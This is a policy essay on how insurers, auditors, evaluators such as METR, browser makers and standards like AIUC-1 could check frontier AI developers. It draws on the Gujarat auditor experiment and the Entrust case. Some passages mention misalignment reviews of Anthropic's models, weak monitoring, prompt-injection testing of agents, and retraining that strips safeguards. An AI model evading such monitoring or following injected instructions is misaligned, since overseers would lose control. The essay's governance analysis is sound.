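Insurers have supported serious safety testing before. UL began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment would cause fires. American car insurers fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. The second example is closer to AI, which can also harm people who did not buy it.

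The incentive is weaker for rare losses. In the example above, the insurer has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim, so managers who underpriced the risk could look successful for a decade. For the worst catastrophes, the incentive nearly disappears. Weil points out that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. No insurer could pay for an AI disaster on that scale, so an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

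For these extreme risks, he would keep some public oversight, make insurers disclose their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses reduce the extreme risks. This is plausible for security against hackers, since a thief could use a stolen model for a small fraud or a large attack. It is less plausible for tests of whether a model can help design a virus, which do little to prevent ordinary insurance claims.

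Weil also thinks the government could supervise this system without AI expertise, because it would only set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. But to check that, officials would need some idea of how large the losses might be and whether one faulty model might cause thousands of claims at once. That would take some AI expertise, though less than licensing would.

Writers also disagree about whether verification must come before insurance. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act partly on the grounds that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, so verification must come first. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before they had any record of satellite losses, and that they can charge more when a developer is hard to assess. Both plans need competent evaluators, but an insurer has a better reason than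 a developer to want an honest assessment from them.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India* describes the safeguards already in place. Auditors needed accreditation and could not do other consulting for the plants they audited. Each team could do at most 15 audits a year, and the regulator could in principle remove inaccurate auditors from the scheme. Gujarat therefore had, on paper, much of what supporters of licensing propose for AI.

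Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. From 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor picked for it at random.
2. A central pool, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a fixed fee.
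3. An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of plants to check the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, probably because an honest report could get them into trouble with the regulator.

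Because chance decided which plants got the new system, the difference between the groups is good evidence that it caused the improvement. The study is much weaker evidence about which of the four changes mattered most, since the plants got them as a package. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment of auditors in 2015, along with fixed fees and rechecks.

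The experiment supports Weil's diagnosis, since accredited auditors whom the plants chose and paid misled the regulator on a large scale. But it weakens the case for his remedy, because Gujarat kept its private auditors and made them more honest without insurance.

An AI regulator would find the third change hardest to copy. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and see whether the first one lied. But if a second tester gets dangerous help from a model and the first did not, the first may have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky with the prompts.

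### Credit ratings and breast implants

Investors paid for credit ratings until about 1970, when the rating agencies began charging the companies that sold the bonds. A bank with mortgage bonds to sell could ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the most generous. Moody's, one of the largest agencies, gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage bonds in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so not all of these ratings were favours to clients.

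The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP had chosen and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German firm officially authorized to certify medical devices. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

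TÜV said PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. A certifier with no financial tie to PIP might therefore have missed the fraud too if it had followed the same routine. The EU has since made surprise inspections compulsory.

### METR and the developers it reviews

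METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit that measures what frontier models can do on their own and reviews developers' safety claims. It relies on donations, and in late 2025 it was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work (METR, 2025).

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its latest inquiry there but did accept free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other developers have given METR similar help. OpenAI, for example, provided roughly $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack, according to Stan. Credits are less compromising than a fee, because METR can't pay salaries with them and would survive without them. But a developer that provides them still helps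 decide how thorough an investigation can be.

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

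The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and readers can't check that judgment. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, though it did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

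This was not a lenient review. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Still, a veto can influence a reviewer who expects the company to use it, and readers could not see that influence in the finished review.

Anthropic has since given up the veto. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't block their conclusions. The company can still remove sensitive details.

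That exception mattered a great deal in the first results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help rival developers. METR could disclose the removal and identify which findings depended on the missing evidence. It could also publish an unwelcome conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public can now read METR's conclusions but often has to take the reasons on trust, so it matters a great deal who METR's staff are.

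Critics doubt that these overseers are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

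In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the conflict-of-interest rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, don't cover recent jobs at the company under review, past consulting or pending job offers. He also finds that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also soften a report for fear that the company won't invite it back. Some of these gaps are easy to close. For instance, the Forum could bar evaluators from joining a company for a year after reviewing it. Social ties are harder to avoid because the people who understand frontier models best belong to a small field, and many know one another.

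Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture has more obvious conflicts of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and other signatories published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Accenture seems to fail the document's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

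Anthropic's own test is that an evaluator should neither own shares in the company it evaluates nor depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, so it might meet the second condition. But a firm that uses and promotes Claude still has something to lose by publishing a damning report about it.

### Comparing the remedies

An evaluator can come under pressure through its income, its access to models or its staff's careers, and no single remedy deals with all three.

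| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Hopes of a job at the developer |
| Pooled fees | A developer withholding payment | Influence over whoever runs the pool |
| Rotation | Long, comfortable relationships | Loss of hard-won knowledge |
| Public funding | Dependence on industry money | Dependence on politicians |
| Guaranteed access | A developer shutting out its critics | Misleading or incomplete information |
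| Freedom to publish | A developer suppressing bad news | Removal of the evidence |

Random assignment and pooled fees would do the most to keep verifiers independent when developers pay them. Both worked in Gujarat, but only as part of a package of measures, and Gujarat had hundreds of plants. If only three organisations can test a frontier model properly, a developer can build good relations with all three. Random assignment also faces political resistance. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex bonds, but the final law replaced this plan with a study, and the SEC never adopted the plan.

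A pooled fund for AI oversight would be cheap compared with the industry's income. A 0.1 per cent levy on the revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion a year would raise $50 million annually, five times CAISI's budget. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic accepts that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly, but neither exists yet. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body to accredit evaluators and provide funding. Tech Policy Press warns that without something like it, many evaluators are so small that they could become dependent on the companies they assess.

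Public money would free evaluators from depending on the firms they check, but could expose them to pressure from a government that wants its own country's developers to win. A mixture of public money, a levy and donations would be safer than any of these alone, because no single funder could close an evaluator down.

Rotating evaluators looks less useful for now. EU law generally makes large companies change their accounting firm after ten years, but there are far more accountants than AI evaluators. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for their latest inquiry, and a replacement would have to learn much of the same material. To preserve that knowledge, a developer could keep its main evaluator and copy Gujarat's rechecks by having a second one repeat part of the work each year.

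METR already takes no fees, so it would gain most from guaranteed access and greater freedom to publish. The multi-year contracts that Nguyen and colleagues propose would make it harder for a developer to punish a critical report by refusing access to its next model. A law could go further and bar developers from refusing access. Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, since a rival or a terrorist could use it. In those cases, a government scientist with the right clearance could read the full report and state publicly whether the withheld evidence supports the evaluator's conclusion.

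## What makes firms obey a body that is not a government?

Oil tankers can't dock at most large oil ports without insurance against spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's oil exports collapsed without a naval blockade. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank paper that Fathom sponsored, uses the episode to show how much power a gatekeeper can have over firms it does not own or govern.

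A private body that writes rules for AI could borrow this kind of power if a gatekeeper refused to deal with firms that broke them. Four conditions make that likely to work:

1. There are few gatekeepers, or they all apply the same rule, so a firm can't simply go to another one.
2. Firms badly need what the gatekeeper controls.
3. The gatekeeper can see when a firm breaks the rule.
4. The gatekeeper can afford to turn the firm away.

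### How Entrust lost the browsers

Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, work under a private rule that meets all four conditions. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site sends the browser a certificate in which one of these authorities confirms that the site's owner controls its web address. Each browser keeps a list of the authorities it trusts.

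The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the rules on what an authority must check, what a certificate must contain and how quickly the authority must cancel a faulty one. Entrust, quoted in The Stack's *Google to block sites using Entrust certificates in bombshell move*, described an authority as an entity that must meet these requirements. The Forum can't fine anyone, but a browser maker can remove an authority from its list of trusted authorities.

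In March 2024 Entrust, an American company, turned out to have issued more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required piece of information. The omission put no one in danger, but the rules gave Entrust five days to cancel the certificates. It resisted because replacing them would inconvenience its customers. Outsiders could follow the case because Chrome accepts only certificates that appear in public logs, which anyone can search for errors, and issuers have to explain their failures in public reports.

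Google announced on 27 June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Entrust's chief executive called the decision disappointing and promised to do better (Wilkinson, 2024, *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*).

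Anyone using Chrome to visit a site with an Entrust certificate issued after 11 November 2024 would see a full-page warning. According to DigiCert, a rival certificate seller, Apple set its cut-off at 15 November and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, set its at 30 November. A website that needs to reach the public can't use a certificate that these browsers reject.

Entrust began reselling another authority's certificates, and in January 2025 it sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo. The company survived because it also sold other products, such as equipment for making payment cards.

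Google could impose this penalty with little risk of losing users, largely because it took effect gradually. Certificates issued before the deadline kept working until they expired, so customers had months to find another supplier and few Chrome users saw a broken site. If Chrome had rejected every Entrust certificate overnight, people locked out of their bank's website might have blamed Chrome and switched browsers. Google had used a similar gradual approach in 2017 against Symantec, a much larger authority, which then sold its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million.

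Google also issues certificates, so it was judging a competitor in Entrust, which had no independent panel to appeal to. An AI version of the system would probably have the same weakness. The public record of Entrust's failures and the similar decisions by Apple and Mozilla make it unlikely that Google acted just to hurt a rival, but without that record, outsiders would have had little evidence for judging its motives.

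### How a private mark became compulsory

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an electrical testing body, shows how insurers and local governments can reinforce each other. William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, persuaded fire insurers to fund UL in 1894. UL later let manufacturers put its mark on products that passed its tests.

A manufacturer could legally sell an untested lamp, but insurers could charge more for a building with unapproved equipment or refuse to insure it. Fire insurers in many cities set their rates jointly, so the owner couldn't easily find a more lenient insurer.

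Local law then made the mark harder to avoid. In 1896 insurers helped found the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many cities adopted. Under such codes, an inspector can refuse to approve a building if no recognised laboratory has tested its equipment. According to CSIS, insurers still help enforce building codes by grading how rigorously each community applies them, and communities with poor grades pay higher premiums.

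Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that AI is now where electricity was when insurers helped make it safer, and that insurers can do the same for AI. The comparison works best for common accidents, such as an AI agent giving customers wrong refunds. Electrical fires were frequent and investigators could often trace them to a faulty product, so insurers soon learned which tests were worth requiring. Insurers can't learn this way from rare catastrophes.

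### Who could close the gate on an AI developer?

Cloud companies rent out the computers that train and run many AI models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys proposals for these companies to check customers' identities, keep records and enforce rules. They can act quickly. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because of violent posts, and Parler was offline for about a month.

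Cloud companies would find it much harder to drop a frontier developer. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI. If Amazon cut off Anthropic, it would damage its own investment. A cloud company also can't tell from a customer's computer usage whether a model is dangerous, and reading users' conversations to find out would invade their privacy.

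Large buyers have less bargaining power than their size suggests. CSIS reports that big companies accept contract terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of developers sell frontier models. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

Buyers have won better terms on copyright. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect business customers from copyright claims over its AI tools, and within months OpenAI and Adobe had made similar promises. But the big developers' promises generally don't cover deaths or cyberattacks. Buyers press hardest on their own legal risks, which don't include many of the dangers to other people.

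Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, are more hopeful about insurance, auditing and purchasing rules, though they don't claim that markets alone can protect the public. Their case depends on companies disclosing AI risks in a standard form, so that insurers and buyers can compare them.

Most insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. More than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 to exclude it from some policies, and state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. These exclusions could seriously hurt a small company whose customers insist on insurance, but they affect a frontier developer much less. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Big companies can also set up a "captive", an insurer that they own and that covers only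 them.

Even insurers that offer cover may not improve safety. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making clients more secure. CSIS blames this partly on insurers' inability to see inside their clients' systems. It wants licensed verifiers, which Fathom promotes, to inspect AI systems.

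Apple and Google control almost all phone app stores outside China, so they can press firms to follow their rules by threatening to remove apps. Both removed the social network Parler in January 2021, and Apple let it back that May after Parler tightened its moderation. They would have less leverage over AI firms, because people can use a chatbot through a web browser and businesses connect to models directly. Google would also be judging its competitors if it oversaw AI apps.

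| Gatekeeper | Few alternatives? | Do developers need it? | Can it see a breach? | Can it afford to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser makers, for certificates | Yes | Yes | Yes, in public logs | Yes, if it acts gradually |
| Cloud companies | Yes | Mostly, but some developers own data centres | Rarely without outside tests | Hard with a major customer |
| Large buyers | No | Only as a group | Rarely without an audit | Hard, with so few sellers |
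| Insurers | Few offer much cover | Frontier developers, not yet | Only if developers give access | Yes |
| App stores | Yes | Partly | Only what the app does publicly | Yes for small apps |

None of the AI gatekeepers matches the browser makers on every condition. A law could most easily change this for insurers, because developers would need them if liability insurance were compulsory.

### A certificate for AI agents

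The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, is trying to turn insurers and buyers into gatekeepers for AI agents. It sells insurance and maintains AIUC-1, a standard that covers areas such as security, reliability and privacy. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand".

To get a certificate, a company must have an accredited auditor check its controls and must have its agent tested. Some of the tests try prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) says one of its AI products went through more than 900 tests, though the count is weak evidence of how hard they were. According to Sensiba, an auditing firm with provisional accreditation, testers repeat the checks every quarter and AIUC updates the standard just as often. AIUC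 requires the certificate for its insurance, which covers up to $50 million per customer.

In 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) began offering AIUC-1 alongside SOC 2 examinations, as Desai describes. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on how well a company protects its customers' data. No general law requires one, but many businesses won't buy software from a supplier without it. The pairing therefore introduces AIUC-1 to buyers who already reject suppliers for lacking a SOC 2 report. Buyers can also look up certificates in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

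Almost everyone promoting AIUC-1 has something to sell. AIUC sells the insurance, accountants sell the examinations, and Desai's firm, Schellman, audits companies against the standard. According to Schellman, more than 60 security chiefs from large companies belong to the standard's consortium, so buyers have some influence over it too. AIUC earns more if many companies pass, but a worthless certificate would lead to insurance claims. How much that restrains AIUC depends on how much of the losses it bears itself rather than passing to other insurers.

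There seems to be no public evidence yet that agents certified under AIUC-1 cause fewer losses. The standard also applies more to products built on frontier models than to the models themselves. A bank that insists on certification can make its supplier's customer-service agent more reliable, but this puts little pressure on the model's developer to test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

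### An insurer that developers own

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers, who would own it, share its losses and keep any surplus. They would pay into a common pool, and the insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and fund shared safety research. Dattani argues that lawsuits are too slow for this job and usually end in a settlement written by lawyers, without experts finding out what went wrong.

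Dattani wrote the article with Kvist and Cristian Trout. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, and Trout works there, so all three have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Dattani has also served on the board of METR, which reviews some of the developers that would join.

Suppose five developers share all losses equally, and one of them causes $1 billion of damage. Each of the other four pays $200 million for an accident it didn't cause, so each has a reason to check that the others are careful.

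But $200 million is less than two days' revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion a year. If skipping a safety test let the developer release a model a week earlier, the extra sales might exceed its share of the damage. The pool would have to pay for much larger accidents before its members had a strong reason to restrain one another.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives a fuller design, based on research that AIUC did not fund. A law would require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons, and would bar them from using captives (insurers they own themselves). Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout each year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Trout expects ordinary insurers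 to refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

The developers would then have to form a mutual, or the government could make insurers offer joint cover at a higher price. Trout doubts that developers would create a mutual without such a law. The proposal therefore relies on government to get rivals to join and stay, which is the hardest part.

Trout notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers reducing harm involve mutuals, whose members know the business and can put pressure on one another. These cases are suggestive, but a list of successes can't show how often mutuals fail. Some investor-owned insurers also work hard at prevention. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

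A mutual might even hold safety standards down. In a negligence lawsuit, a court often compares what a company did with normal practice in its industry. If one insurer covers the whole industry, a new safety method could raise the standard the court applies and make every member easier to sue. Trout recognises this danger and prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The mutual could then save money only by preventing harm.

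Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a law that would make developers collectively liable for catastrophic damage. This would also give them a reason to watch one another, and they could not escape the liability by leaving a mutual.

### Can anyone insure a catastrophe?

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims, or $100 million, and the chance of more than 20 claims is well below 1 per cent. If all 1,000 companies rely on the same AI model and a single fault would hit them all, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer faces a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion bill.

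Frontier AI looks more like the second case. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that more than 80 per cent of business deployments depend on three model providers. They also warn that a disaster causing $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

Trout finds that insurers have done fairly well at pricing rare disasters they knew to expect, such as nuclear accidents and deaths from pandemics, but that the September 2001 attacks and the business closures of COVID-19 caught them by surprise. One remedy is to make them think about a disaster in advance. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* reports that the US Treasury asks insurers each year to estimate what an imagined terrorist attack would cost them, and that at least 90 per cent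 of the relevant insurers respond. A similar exercise for AI could reveal that many insurers were exposed to the same model, but not how likely a disaster was.

The United States insures nuclear power in layers, and Trout and colleagues outline a similar scheme for AI. As CSIS describes it, private insurance would cover about the first $500 million, an industry fund would cover losses up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. If the fund held $20 billion and a disaster cost $60 billion, private insurance and the fund would pay about a third, and taxpayers would pay the remaining $39.5 billion.

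Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose some or all of their value if a disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers with worse safety practices should pay higher interest. That would reward caution before anything went wrong, but it would require an independent safety score. Whoever produced the score would face the same pressures as a credit-rating agency.

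Arrangements like these could plausibly compensate the victims of a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars, though money can't compensate people who have died. But like compulsory insurance, they would do much less to prevent a far larger disaster, because developers would pay nothing more once the industry's fund ran out.

### Firms and people outside the system

A gatekeeper's power can extend to foreign firms. In 2015 Chrome stopped trusting a certificate authority linked to the Chinese government after the authority let another company create false certificates for Google's sites. The authority was outside American control, but it needed Chrome's trust for its certificates to work in the browser. Similarly, a foreign AI developer might accept a private safety standard if American app stores and business customers insisted on it.

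A private body can't enforce its rules by denying firms access to a system if their country can build an alternative. In 2022, after sanctions kept some Russian websites from renewing their certificates, Russia created its own certificate authority, and the Russian company Yandex accepted it in its browser. A Chinese developer with Chinese customers and a Chinese cloud provider likewise has little need for an American auditor's approval.

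A self-regulator's membership rules may also leave some developers out. Thomas would require developers to join if they had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ansari points out that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴, a hundredth of the threshold, in another that does more computing each time it answers a question.

Ansari examines ways to oversee models while people use them. Of 20 methods for monitoring use, verifying claims about it or enforcing limits on it, 15 rely on technology that major companies already operate. That doesn't mean the methods are ready to use as regulation. Ansari rated them alone, and a second person who checked seven of the ratings agreed exactly on five.

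The methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not especially skilled. None is adequate against a capable government that runs a model itself. Someone who retrains a model can remove its built-in safeguards, although a cloud company could still check customers' identities or cut them off.

A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home avoids the controls that cloud providers, app stores and insurers can impose, and nobody else can see what they ask the model to do. The last gatekeepers are the funders, insurers and hosting companies that can refuse to support the developer before it publishes the weights.
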